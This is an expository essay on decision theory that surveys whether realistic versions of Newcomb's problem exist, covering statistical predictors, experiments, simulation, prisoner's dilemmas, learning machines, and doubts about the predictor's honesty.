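José Luis Bermúdez doubts that any real person could face Newcomb's problem. In his chapter of the 2018 collection, he examines real-life examples offered by other philosophers and argues that none is genuine. He sees no point in inventing "increasingly baroque explanations" of how a mysterious being predicts people. He ends with a challenge, which Neal quotes, to describe a decision in full, show that it meets the conditions of the problem, and explain convincingly how a rational player could come to have the conditional probabilities those conditions require.

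The last demand is the hardest to meet if, as Bermúdez holds, a well-informed player learns nothing about the forecast from her own choice. Spencer reports Bermúdez's conclusion as the claim that ideal agents cannot face a Newcomb problem. The other contributors to the collection argue or assume that such problems are possible.

Other doubts are milder. Ahmed rejects most of the proposed real-life cases but accepts some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher R. A. Briggs argues in the abstract of a talk, *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, that cases in which the theories disagree are rare, and that one can often handle them by changing other parts of the problem's description, without settling the dispute. For example, someone who cooperates in a real prisoner's dilemma may care about her partner. Once her payoffs include that, both theories may recommend cooperating.

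Schwarz holds that believing in a predictor is enough to face the problem, and *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* describes how an experimenter could produce that belief. You have swallowed a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter shows you an open box with $10 and a closed box with either $1,000 or nothing, and the money will go to your favourite charity. He says that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he has filled the closed box only if you took one box then. Day after day, you have watched him do this with other people, who could be paid actors, and he was always right. Schwarz expects that many of us would be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. With these prizes, evidential and causal decision theory conflict if a full box is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing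 by more than 0.01.

If a suitable drug exists, the experimenter could also run the procedure honestly on the second of two days. But this gives a CDT player a reason, absent from the original problem, to take one box. She hears the same story on both days, so she can't be sure which day it is. If it is the first day, taking one box loses her $10 today but causes the experimenter to put $1,000 in tomorrow's box. Under CDT she should therefore take one box if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that it is the first day.

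### Sorting players into groups

Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge with a predictor that needs only ordinary records and statistics. Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, including their fondness for popcorn and skill at backgammon, so they very probably also differ in how often they take one box. The predictor sorts players by facts such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then predicts each player's choice from how others in the same group have chosen.

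Suppose that 80% of players belong to a large group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a small group in which 55% do. The obvious rule is to forecast two-boxing for everyone in the large group and one-boxing for everyone in the small one. The predictor is then right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two accuracies equal, it has to forecast one-boxing for a few members of the large group, chosen at random. Let p be the probability that it does so for any given member. Out of every 100 players, 15 take one box, of whom 4 are in the large group and 11 in the small one. The other 85 take both boxes, and 76 of them are in the large group. The accuracies are:

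With one-boxers: (4p + 11)/15

With two-boxers: 76(1 − p)/85

The predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, at about 77%, when p is about 0.139. That is the best it can do with these two groups if its accuracy must be the same for both choices. Under EDT, a player who applies the 77% figure to herself values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, so the theories conflict.

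| | Share of players | Share who take one box | One-boxers who find the million | Two-boxers who find the million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 80% | 5% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Small group | 20% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Everybody | 100% | 15% | 77% | 23% |

The pattern is the same as in the survey of smokers. One-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full in the whole population, but it is no evidence within either group.

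Making a predictor equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers can lead to odd forecasts. Suppose that a tenth of players belong to a group in which 40% take one box, and that nobody outside the group ever does. The predictor can be right about 94% of one-boxers and 94% of two-boxers, but only by forecasting one-boxing for 94% of the group, even though most of the group takes both boxes.

More facts about each player allow better forecasts, but they are harder to use. Twenty yes-or-no facts divide people into more than a million groups, and the predictor would have to watch hundreds of millions of players to count the choices in each. Neal suggests a statistical model in which the facts and the choice are related only in pairs, so it needs just 231 numbers. The model may be wrong in detail, so the predictor should use it only to sort people into a few groups by their estimated chance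 of one-boxing. It can then measure each group's actual rate with a new sample.

These rates are hard to measure. People's answers about a hypothetical million may differ from their choices with a real one, so the predictor has to observe people who think the game is real, which means misleading the early players about its record. The rates may also depend on the accuracy that players hear about. If they are told 77%, fewer of them might take one box than if they are told 95%, and the new rates might support a different accuracy. The predictor therefore looks for a fixed point by announcing an accuracy, measuring the resulting rates, and trying a lower figure with new people if the rates don't allow that accuracy.

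Neal concedes that there might be no accuracy above 50.05% that a predictor could still achieve after players were told it. Players told 70% might be predictable only 65% of the time, those told 65% only 60%, and so on down to chance. He thinks this is unlikely, since hearing a lower figure might persuade more people to take both boxes but would not obviously make them harder to predict.

### What the player must not know

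The conflict between the theories disappears if the player knows both her group and the predictor's rule. In the example, a member of the large group who knows both can work out that her box is full with probability 0.139 whatever she does. One-boxing is then worth $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000 under both EDT and CDT. In the small group, the values are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. The game show invented in *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019), in which Cassandra interviews a philosophy student, fails for this reason.

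The 77% figure applies to a player who doesn't know her group, even if she knows everything else, including what the groups are, their sizes, their one-boxing rates and the predictor's rule. Nearly everyone knows their age and height, but most people don't know their brain volume or which variants of a gene they carry.

She might also know her group but not how its members tend to choose. Her own choice is then a clue, since taking one box suggests that people like her often do and that the predictor has noticed. Neal calculates her probability that the forecast is right, assuming that there are two groups, that the predictor is right 70% of the time, and that she started with no idea of the rates. If the groups are equally large, the probability is exactly 0.7, whichever choice she makes. If they contain 80% and 20% of players, it is 0.717 for a member of the large group and 0.631 for a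 member of the small one. Such ignorance is common even among experts. When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard of Newcomb's problem, he assumed that nearly everybody would take both boxes and that a predictor could be right 90% of the time by always predicting that.

Private knowledge is the greatest threat to such a predictor. A player may have thought of an unusual argument for taking both boxes, and suspect that a predictor who sorts people by birthplace and height could not have foreseen it. Neal models this with a trait that the player knows about and the predictor doesn't. If 20% of people share the trait, and the groups are equal and everything else is as before, the player's probability that the forecast is right falls from 0.7 to 0.562, still well above the 0.5005 at which the theories begin to conflict.

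In the worst of Neal's examples, the player has strong expectations about how each group chooses. Her probability that the forecast is right is 0.769 if she takes one box and only 0.287 if she takes both. Neal says this fails his condition that the accuracy is the same for both choices. But the two probabilities add up to 1.056, and EDT favors one-boxing whenever the sum is more than 1.001. Here it values one-boxing at $769,000 and two-boxing at $714,000, while CDT still favors two-boxing. The theories can therefore disagree in a realistic case even if it doesn't meet Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem.

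Neal admits that only an experiment could show whether a valid problem of this kind is achievable, and that practical obstacles make one unlikely. For his purposes, it is enough that we can easily imagine such a case without anything fantastic. Bermúdez could answer that an ideal player would have found out her group and its habits. But his challenge is about a rational player, and a rational person may be unable to measure her brain or obtain the predictor's survey. If rationality does not require information she can't get, Neal has met the challenge.

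### The right choice against such a predictor

Both sides can accept that a common cause links the player's choice to the forecast. Viger and colleagues infer that she should take one box. They assume that the predictor succeeds by detecting signs of what a player will choose, which she may not notice herself. For example, people's attitudes tend to be correlated, so someone with left-wing views probably supports gun registration. In their comparison with a golf swing, a golfer with a sore shoulder plans to stop as soon as she has hit the ball. The follow-through cannot affect a ball that has already left, but she will keep hitting bad shots because she cannot start the swing well unless she is going to complete it.

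The golf comparison does not suit Neal's predictor. A golfer who follows through hits better shots than she would otherwise, but in the 80–20 example, members of the large group who take one box find the million no more often than members who take both. The comparison would work better for a predictor that examined how each person reasons.

Neal thinks that knowing how the predictor works should lead people to take both boxes, and he discusses an example by the philosopher John Pollock. In it, the predictor looks at a gene with two variants, one that inclines people to take one box and one that inclines them to take both. Half of all players have each variant. A player who takes a genetic test learns what is in the closed box. Pollock says that she should then take both boxes whatever the result, so she may as well take both without the test, which earns her $501,000 on average.

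Ahmed replies that her choice is a symptom of what is in the box only until she takes the test, so there is nothing irrational about choosing differently afterwards. His reply is consistent, but it strangely implies that an EDT player should turn down even a free test, although the result could not change what is in the box, unless asking for the test is itself a sign of having one variant. If 90% of people act as their variant inclines them, she values one-boxing at $900,000 before taking the test. If she took it, she would take both boxes and expect $501,000.

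### An experiment with a fictitious program

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came close to running Newcomb's problem in an experiment published in 1992. Forty people first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in a final problem. Participants could take a closed box, which held either 250 points or nothing, or both that box and another holding 20 points. The experimenters also told them that 92% of those who had taken only the closed box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both.

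No such program existed. Of the forty people, 65% took one box and 35% took both. The majority made the choice EDT recommends. Given the stated record, taking one box had an expected value of 0.92 × 250 = 230 points, and taking both 0.17 × 250 + 20 = 62.5 points.

Neal doesn't regard this as a genuine Newcomb problem. Each person earned about $6 in a session of about forty minutes, and the final choice was worth about a dollar, so participants had little reason to think hard or to question the program's record. Ahmed objects that they may have thought the program had detected their initial inclinations, in which case the tickle defence would apply and EDT would have recommended taking both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this, and Schwarz thinks they arguably did face Newcomb's problem.

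The result also doesn't tell us much about which choice is rational. Shafir and Tversky were mainly studying how uncertainty affects decisions. They found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice, although they would defect if they knew it, whatever it was. They called this "quasi-magical thinking" and suggested that it may explain why some people take one box.

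After their experiment, Shafir and Tversky also looked for a real way to predict the choices. They found a simple rule, based on each person's earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. With their prizes, EDT and CDT conflict once the two accuracies add up to more than 1.08, and these add up to 1.41. But they picked the rule after seeing the choices it was meant to predict, which makes it look more accurate than it is, and the 71% represents only ten people. A proper test would apply the rule to new participants and tell them its true accuracy instead of the invented one.

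### Brain scans and key presses

Experimenters have predicted much simpler choices from brain activity. In a 2008 brain-imaging study, Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it, and to report when they had made up their minds. The researchers could predict which button people would press with about 60% accuracy, up to ten seconds before they were aware of deciding. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded single neurons in patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They could predict that a patient was about to decide to move with more than 80% accuracy, 0.7 seconds before the patient was aware of it, but they predicted only when the patient would act, not which option the patient would choose.

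A program can predict people's choices without any brain measurements. Scott Aaronson wrote a short one that predicted which of two keys a person would press next from the patterns in their earlier presses. It was right about 70% of the time, even though people were trying to press the keys as randomly as they could. Aaronson could not beat it, although he knew exactly how it worked.

Accuracies like these are high enough for Newcomb's problem. Gallow uses 60% in his version, where an evil genius scanned your brain several years ago. If she predicted that you would now give her £1,000, she wrote you a cheque for £1,000,000, and otherwise she wrote one for £1,000. Under EDT, paying is worth £599,400 and refusing £400,600. But the experiments' forecasts come only ten seconds before the choice, and the one Slezak proposes comes half a second before, so the player would have no time to think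 once the boxes were filled. The subjects also had no reason to prefer one button to the other, so predicting their presses doesn't show that anyone could predict the outcome of an hour's deliberation.

The brain scans do have an advantage for answering Bermúdez, because the participants were unaware of the activity used to predict their choices and so could not have used it to work out the forecast themselves.

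### Simulating the player

Statistics about other people will not produce an accuracy like 0.9999. A player's choice might depend on whether a particular memory surfaces, or on whether her pencil breaks while she does the sums. Neal argues that to foresee such things, the predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and simulate her thoughts and the room she is in before she begins thinking. Present technology is far from able to do this. Quantum physics also rules out a perfect copy of her brain, since nobody can duplicate a quantum state without disturbing it. A slightly inaccurate simulation might be accurate enough if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does.

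Neal accepts functionalism, the view that whether something is conscious depends on how it works, not what it is made of. If that is right, a sufficiently detailed simulation of the player is conscious and has the same thoughts she does. A player who knows how the predictor works therefore cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. David Lewis had suggested predicting a player with a replica of her, but he did not mention that she might then be the replica.

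This changes the advice that CDT gives. If she is the real player, taking one box loses her $1,000. If she is the simulation, deciding on one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. With even odds on which she is, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

If s is her probability of being the simulation, CDT recommends one-boxing when s × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $1,000, which happens when s is more than about one in a thousand. EDT also recommends one-boxing, so this version can't help us choose between the theories. Neal concludes that the strong intuition for one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor does not support EDT.

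His argument has a gap because it assumes that the simulation cares about the real player's money. In the standard problem, the player cares only about what she herself receives. A simulation receives nothing, so only the possibility that she is real matters to her, and the theories disagree as before. Neal considers this attitude bizarre, because the two players have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which one she is. That is a reasonable view of how people would feel, but it adds a motive to the problem. Someone who rejects functionalism can also be sure that she isn't the simulation, and Neal says that she should then treat the simulation like the statistical predictor. The theories therefore still conflict at high accuracy for players who care only about their own payout and for those who think that simulations are unconscious.

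A predictor might run several imperfect simulations and go with the majority. With three, the best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983 and both boxes otherwise. A single simulation that takes both boxes is outvoted by the other two, so a tiny chance of two-boxing almost never leaves the opaque box empty, and it occasionally gets the real player an extra $1,000. The average gain is only eight cents, but it shows that the player and her simulations need not be treated as a single person who always makes the same choice.

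Simulation would be much easier if the player were a program on an ordinary computer. A predictor could copy the program, run the copy in the same artificial surroundings, and forecast the player's choice perfectly. Neal does not assume that the right choice for such a program would also be right for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs produce two conscious beings or one.

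### Candidates from daily life

The most plausible everyday case is the prisoner's dilemma. David Lewis argued in 1979 that each player faces a Newcomb problem, with the other player's choice in place of the forecast. Neal makes the likeness exact with two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. Each then finds that she can cancel that payment and send $1,000 to herself instead. Whatever the other does, each gains $1,000 by canceling, but both do far better if neither cancels than if both do.

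EDT recommends cooperating only if Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's. Suppose Alice thinks Sue is the same sort of person as herself but has no idea how such people behave. If she considers every proportion of cooperators equally likely, Sue cooperates with probability 2/3 if Alice does and 1/3 if she doesn't, the same figures as in Jeffrey's urn. The more Alice knows about such people, the less evidence her own choice adds about Sue's. Neal calculates that EDT stops recommending cooperation once her knowledge is equivalent to having seen about 1,000 similar people, half of whom cooperated. This makes Bermúdez's argument precise. A well-informed player in this dilemma does stop facing a Newcomb problem, but she needs a lot of information when the stakes are a thousand to one.

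Ahmed defends the case against the tickle defence. Alice may know her inclinations and still not know where her deliberation will end. If she and Sue share an unpredictable way of reasoning, she finds out what it leads to only when she makes her final decision. Bermúdez also objects that a player in a prisoner's dilemma by definition knows nothing about the other's choice. Neal rightly calls this a dispute about terminology, because Alice has to decide what to do whatever we call her situation.

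However, nobody has predicted Alice in particular. Sue's choice is just as good a forecast of any other embezzler like them. Neal compares the dilemma to what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, where the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. It finds out which choice is more popular in some population and fills the closed box for all players if most people take one box, or for none if most take both. A player knows that the majority is 80% but not which choice it favours. If she considers both possibilities equally likely and herself typical, then given that she takes one box, the probability that the box is full is

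0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two, as usual. But the opaque boxes are either all full or all empty, so everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than everyone who takes one, and the argument from winnings favours two-boxers. Anyone with the money to run a survey could set up this version, in which EDT recommends one-boxing even though one-boxers end up poorer.

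Voting has a similar structure. Gallow explains that people who vote only to affect the result have almost no chance of doing so, but voting gives them evidence that others like them are voting too. Here again the evidence weakens as the voter learns more, and she may already have seen surveys of thousands of people. Many people also vote for other reasons, such as a sense of duty, which is the kind of detail Briggs would add to the description. Spencer mentions monetary policy as another possible source of Newcomb problems, and thinks that Robert Grafstein, a contributor to the 2018 collection, sees them throughout social life.

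Calvinists are a purer example, which Schwarz credits to the philosopher Michael Resnik. They believe that God settled long ago who will go to heaven, and that resisting temptation is a sign of being among the chosen. For them, each temptation is a Newcomb problem in which giving in corresponds to taking both boxes. The theology doesn't have to be true, as long as they believe it. But this is a Newcomb problem only if they can't already infer from the temptation itself that they are not chosen, the way smokers can infer the bad news from their urge to smoke.

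Posts on the forum LessWrong have made stronger claims, with titles such as *Newcomb's problem happened to me* (2010) and *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014). These claims are partly right, since people constantly judge one another's character and act on their judgement. An employer hires a candidate because she thinks he won't steal, and a bank lends to people it expects to repay. But the candidate learns that he has the job before he gets a chance to steal. He is then like a player who can see the million, and who should take both boxes according to both EDT and CDT. Fear of getting caught gives him an ordinary reason to be honest on either theory. Everyday cases of this kind rarely separate EDT from CDT. They mostly test FDT, according to which he should be someone the employer would have been right to trust.

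### Machines with a known policy

The people who interact with a machine may know how it behaves before it acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a company lets a car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers do not know which it has chosen. Careful driving will probably look better, because it prevents accidents and adds little time to journeys. But once thousands of cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and journeys become much slower. News reports have described human drivers bullying cautious self-driving cars like this. Similarly, someone may avoid watching a cat video because she knows the website would then recommend many more.

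Bell and colleagues model such situations as Newcomblike decision processes. In the standard model of learning by trial and error, a Markov decision process, the reward depends on the situation and on the act. In a Newcomblike process, it can also depend on the machine's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the machine takes one box, and it fills the closed box with probability p. A full closed box is worth 10 and the open box 5, so the average rewards are:

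One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of p, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. Many learning programs estimate the value of each act from past rewards and increasingly choose whichever act looks best. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps trying all its options and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every act the program takes under it is the best one available, given that the program has that policy. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5.

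The result depends on what the predictor foresees. If it forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the program can't randomize without the predictor noticing, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, and the same kind of program can learn to take one box. Programs that stop exploring can also keep one-boxing, because they never get an accurate estimate of what two-boxing would earn.

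Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and goes there, and you survive only if you are in the other one. The best policy is to choose each city with probability 0.5. A learner that almost always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't follow this policy, so it keeps switching between the cities. However, when some learners play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, they find the best one, which is to play each move a third of the time.

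These examples are realistic because other drivers can learn about the cars by meeting them or reading about them, without any mind reading. But this makes the examples less useful as tests of EDT against CDT. The cars' past behaviour causes the other drivers' expectations, so a company that compares whole policies can use CDT and will count the bullying as an effect of its decision. The conflict arises only for a program that evaluates one act at a time and treats the other drivers' expectations as given. Bell and colleagues also think that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike, since most of what happens around a car depends on what it does, not on its policy.

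Researchers have since looked for learning methods without this weakness. The infra-Bayesian program of Aryal and colleagues, for example, evaluates whole policies. But it was given a description of how the predictor worked, whereas the learners in the 2021 paper had only their rewards to learn from.

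## The predictor whose honesty is simply stipulated

Statements of Newcomb's problem usually say that the predictor never lies and that nobody can touch the boxes once the player starts to think. Neal's conditions require the player's evidence for this to be strong enough that she ignores the chance of being mistaken, but most versions don't say what her evidence is. Schmidtz, in his essay with Sarah Wright, finds it "hard to believe" that the player's choice cannot affect the box, and thinks $1 million is a lot to bet on Nozick's word. He and Wright imagine that the predictor has a second job as a stage magician, and that the closed box is on a stage at the far end of an auditorium with someone thumping around underneath it.

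The objection is that no player could reasonably be as sure of the setup as the story requires. Even readers who agree to accept the story may keep a small doubt that affects their answer, and their intuitions would then be about a different problem.

### Other explanations of a perfect record

A perfect record does not have to come from honest prediction, and the rival explanations support different choices:

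| Why the predictor has never been wrong | What the player should think about her own box | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts honestly and well | The contents cannot change, but they probably match her choice | One box | Two boxes |
| It switches the contents after the choice | The contents depend on her choice | One box | One box |
| It pays actors to pose as earlier players | The record is worthless, and there may be no million | Two boxes | Two boxes |
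| It invites only people whose choices are easy to foresee | It depends on why she received an invitation | Either | Two boxes |

Suspicion alone therefore doesn't favour either choice. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* finds it hard to imagine trusting a predictor's skill more than its ability to fake the evidence. He would take both boxes, "all the more betting on causality". That makes sense if he suspects planted witnesses, as the people in Shafir and Tversky's experiment could rightly have suspected an invented record. But if he suspects that the contents are switched after he chooses, his choice affects them, and betting on causality means taking one box.

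### How much doubt CDT can tolerate

According to Neal, McKay suggested in 2004 that someone facing an apparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor might reasonably suspect that her choice influences the earlier prediction. McKay decided that backward causation "brings in a whole host of new problems" and turned to the possibility of cheating, which requires only ordinary causation.

Let t be the player's credence that the contents respond to her choice, so that the closed box holds the million if she takes one box and nothing if she takes both. Let p be her probability that the box is full if the contents do not respond. Her CDT values are:

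One-boxing: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: t × $1,000 + (1 − t) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The terms containing p cancel, and one-boxing is better by

t × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Under CDT she should therefore take one box if t is above 0.001. At t = 0.01, one-boxing is worth $9,000 more than two-boxing. EDT also recommends one-boxing, so the case no longer distinguishes the two theories. Someone who feels strongly that one-boxing is right might be following CDT with a 1% suspicion of trickery, and her intuition would then be no evidence against CDT.

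Cheating is only one possibility that contributes to t. Another is that one-boxing causes the earlier forecast, which Price and Liu (2018) discuss in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*. A player who thinks there is one chance in 500 that this is true of Newcomb's problem should take one box under CDT, even if she trusts the predictor completely.

This makes Neal's condition about the player's certainty harder to relax than his conditions about accuracy. He lets the accuracy vary slightly, which is harmless because each theory gives the same advice at R = 0.89 as at R = 0.91. But allowing even a 0.01 chance of cheating would reverse CDT's advice.

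A CDT player can also win more by doubting the predictor. Suppose an honest predictor foresees the choices of two CDT players. One trusts it completely, and the other has a credence of 0.002 that it cheats. The trusting player takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The suspicious one takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000, although her suspicion was false. Schmidtz recommends insisting, before the prediction, that the box stand on the magician's trapdoor. The predictor will then foresee that you will be unsure of the setup and take one box. We should therefore check that people trust the predictor equally when we compare the winnings of those who follow different theories.

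### Whether readers accept the story

Schmidtz tests intuitions by varying how sure the player can be that the closed box's contents won't change. Suppose you are walking out of the door with the closed box under your arm, and somebody runs up and offers you the $1,000. Schmidtz thinks it is uncontroversial that you should take it. If so, people who one-box in the original problem must have suspected that the money could still disappear.

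But a convinced follower of EDT would not necessarily take the $1,000. If the forecast was about whether she would take the money at the door, refusing is still evidence that the box is full. The test therefore separates people who one-box out of suspicion from those who one-box because of what their choice indicates. Making the closed box transparent is a worse test because it shows the player what is in the box, which removes EDT's reason for one-boxing. Schmidtz thinks it changes only her confidence that her choice has no effect on the contents.

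Surveys do not show how common such suspicion is. The LessWrong post reports that 40 philosophy undergraduates favoured one box and 35 favoured two, while specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes by 19 to 8. Specialists may be more practised at accepting a stipulation, which would fit Schmidtz's explanation. But in a 2012 survey, LessWrong readers, who are also used to stories about reliable predictors, favoured one box by 726 to 78. They had mostly read arguments for one-boxing, so the difference may come from what each group has read.

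### A true record of the wrong people

An honest predictor can still have a record that gives the player no evidence about her own box. Suppose it invites only people who have published what they would do in Newcomb's problem, and always predicts that they will do what they said. It has been right about all five hundred players, who include one-boxers, two-boxers and careful thinkers, as Neal requires.

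Suppose the next player has published a defence of one-boxing and knows how the predictor works. She can infer that her box is full, so under both EDT and CDT she should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. No earlier player went back on what they had written, so the predictor's perfect record is no evidence about what happens to someone who does.

Suppose instead that a guest falls ill and her replacement has never written about the problem. The predictor has no basis for a forecast, so it tosses a coin. If the replacement knows this, then under EDT one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000. The record is irrelevant to her only if the predictor has almost no skill with people like her. If it would be right about her 52.5% of the time, one-boxing is worth $525,000 and two-boxing is worth $476,000.

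The predictor's record may still apply to a player who has no idea why it invited her. If it invites only people it can predict, her invitation is evidence that it can predict her. She needs to know whether it chose her in the same way as the others.

Schmidtz describes an extreme case in which somebody tells every player that the predictor has no million and always leaves the closed box empty. Everybody takes both boxes, so a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is never wrong. He says this is the only scenario he knows that makes sense of a predictor who is never wrong when the choice has no effect on the box. Schmidt describes another, in which dwarfs calculate a player's behaviour from the particles in her body.

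### What a long run of successes shows

Another reader of the LessWrong post asked whether anyone had written out the Bayesian updating for Newcomb's problem, that is, how the record should change the player's beliefs. In the version in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor has been right on each of 100 observed occasions. Consider three explanations of such a run:

- An honest predictor, who is right 99% of the time.
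- A cheat, who switches the contents after each choice and so always appears to be right.
- A guesser, who is right half the time.

Suppose the player starts with credences of 1% that she faces an honest predictor, 0.01% that she faces a cheat, and 98.99% that she faces a guesser. After each success, she multiplies each credence by the probability of that success if that explanation were true, then rescales the credences so that they add up to 1.

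| Successes in a row | Honest predictor | Cheat | Guesser | Better choice under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% | Two boxes, by $900 |
| 10 | 89.4% | 1.0% | 9.6% | One box, by $8,900 |
| 100 | 97.3% | 2.7% | about 0% | One box, by $25,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 99.6% | about 0% | One box, by $994,700 |

EDT recommends one box in every row, so the theories disagree only until the fourth success, which raises the player's credence in a cheat to about 0.0014. The run quickly rules out the guesser, but it is also evidence for cheating, because an honest predictor who is right 99% of the time would rarely be right a thousand times in a row. If the honest predictor never made mistakes either, both would produce the same record, and the player's credence in cheating would settle at 1/101, or about 0.01, which is still ten times the threshold.

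The chooser's starting credences matter a great deal. In Crooked Timber's *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016), an economist would bet at a million to one against Newcomb's being existing, and thinks a being that rewards greed is just as likely. He says that if Newcomb's being appeared anyway, he would admit he had bet wrong and take both boxes. But suppose he gives an honest predictor one chance in a million and a cheat one in 10,000. After a hundred successes, he should be 99.6% sure that he faces a cheat, so under CDT he should take one box.

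Better evidence can lower the player's credence in cheating. She could watch games in which the box stays locked in a glass case, or in which the players carry it home before they choose. Suppose a cheat can beat such precautions only half the time. If she has already seen 100 successes without them, 20 more with them reduce her credence in cheating from 2.7% to about three in a hundred million. CDT then recommends taking both boxes again.

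But these precautions work only against tricks she can imagine. A cheat clever enough to beat all of them would also have produced 120 successes. To keep her credence in this cheat below 0.001, she must have initially thought an honest predictor was about 3,300 times more likely than this cheat.

### What a truthful simulator can say

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the player in detail, as Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to. The simulation has to include what the predictor tells her. If the predictor tells the real player, "I have already simulated you and filled the box," the simulated player hears the same words. This is false for her, because nobody has simulated her yet.

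If simulations are not conscious, the predictor has deceived nobody. But if functionalism is right, a detailed enough simulation is conscious, so the predictor has lied to the simulated player and we cannot also stipulate that it always tells the truth. A player who is certain of its honesty will conclude from the announcement that she is real, but the simulated player will reason the same way and be wrong. The predictor's reputation cannot settle the matter either, since it comes from what the predictor has told real people.

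The predictor could give the simulated player a different message that is true, such as "I will fill a box according to what you do now." A simulated CDT player who wants the real player to have the money takes one box, because her choice causes the predictor to put the million in it. The real player hears that the predictor has already filled the box, takes both, and leaves with $1,001,000. The predictor has been honest with both players, but its forecast was wrong because it simulated a different situation.

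Alternatively, like the predictor who simulates a TDT player, it could tell both players, "Either you are a simulation, or I have already simulated you and filled the box." The simulated situation then matches the real one. But the announcement gives the player reason to think she may be the simulation. If she cares about the real player's money, Neal's argument for one-boxing under CDT applies.

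The predictor could also leave out its method and say only that it fills real players' boxes according to its forecasts. This is also true for both players, but a player who wonders how the forecasts can be so accurate may think of simulation on her own.

A predictor who sorts players by birthplace and height avoids this difficulty, because only the real player hears "I have predicted your choice," and for that player it is true. The puzzle therefore affects only predictors who simulate people, and the theories already conflict at levels of accuracy that a predictor can reach without simulating anyone.

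### Certainty by stipulation

Defenders of the problem can reply that the player is certain of the setup because that is part of the story. Physics problems work the same way. A student asked how fast a block slides down a frictionless slope doesn't answer the question by saying that every slope has friction. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz says that it doesn't matter whether such cases could easily arise in a world like ours, as long as we clearly understand what they would involve. If a theory gives clearly bad advice in a coherent case, that is a problem for the theory, however unlikely the case is.

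Huw Price has denied that we understand this case. As Schwarz reports his 1992 argument, anyone who thinks the contents of the box depend evidentially on her choice must also think they depend on it causally, whatever the story says. If Price is right, no stipulation can produce the player the problem requires, who accepts the evidential dependence but not the causal one. But a common cause, such as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, seems able to make a choice evidence for an outcome it doesn't influence.

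The defence succeeds against the claim that the problem is meaningless. It also suits CDT, whose advice stays the same when a very small doubt replaces certainty. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 at t = 0 and by $500 at t = 0.0005, so the stipulated case is a good approximation for a player who is almost certain that the predictor is honest. The approximation fails once t passes 0.001, because one-boxing is then better.

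A player who can never be certain that the predictor is honest can still use the verdict for the certain case, but only as one part of her calculation. Two-boxing gains her $1,000 if the contents are fixed and loses her $999,000 if they respond to her choice, and she can't learn from the stipulation how likely that is. Intuitions are also harder to control by stipulation than calculations are, since a reader can set the probability of a trapdoor to zero on paper and still feel uneasy about it.

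Smaller differences between the prizes make the test much less sensitive to doubt. With $1,000 in the open box, the thresholds are:

| Prize in the closed box | EDT recommends one box if R is above | CDT recommends one box if t is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| $10,000 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| $2,000 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| $1,500 | 0.833 | 0.667 |

With a $2,000 prize and R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $1,800 under EDT and two-boxing is worth $1,200. A CDT player takes both boxes even if she thinks there is a 40% chance that the predictor is cheating, so the theories still conflict when the player has serious doubts about the setup.

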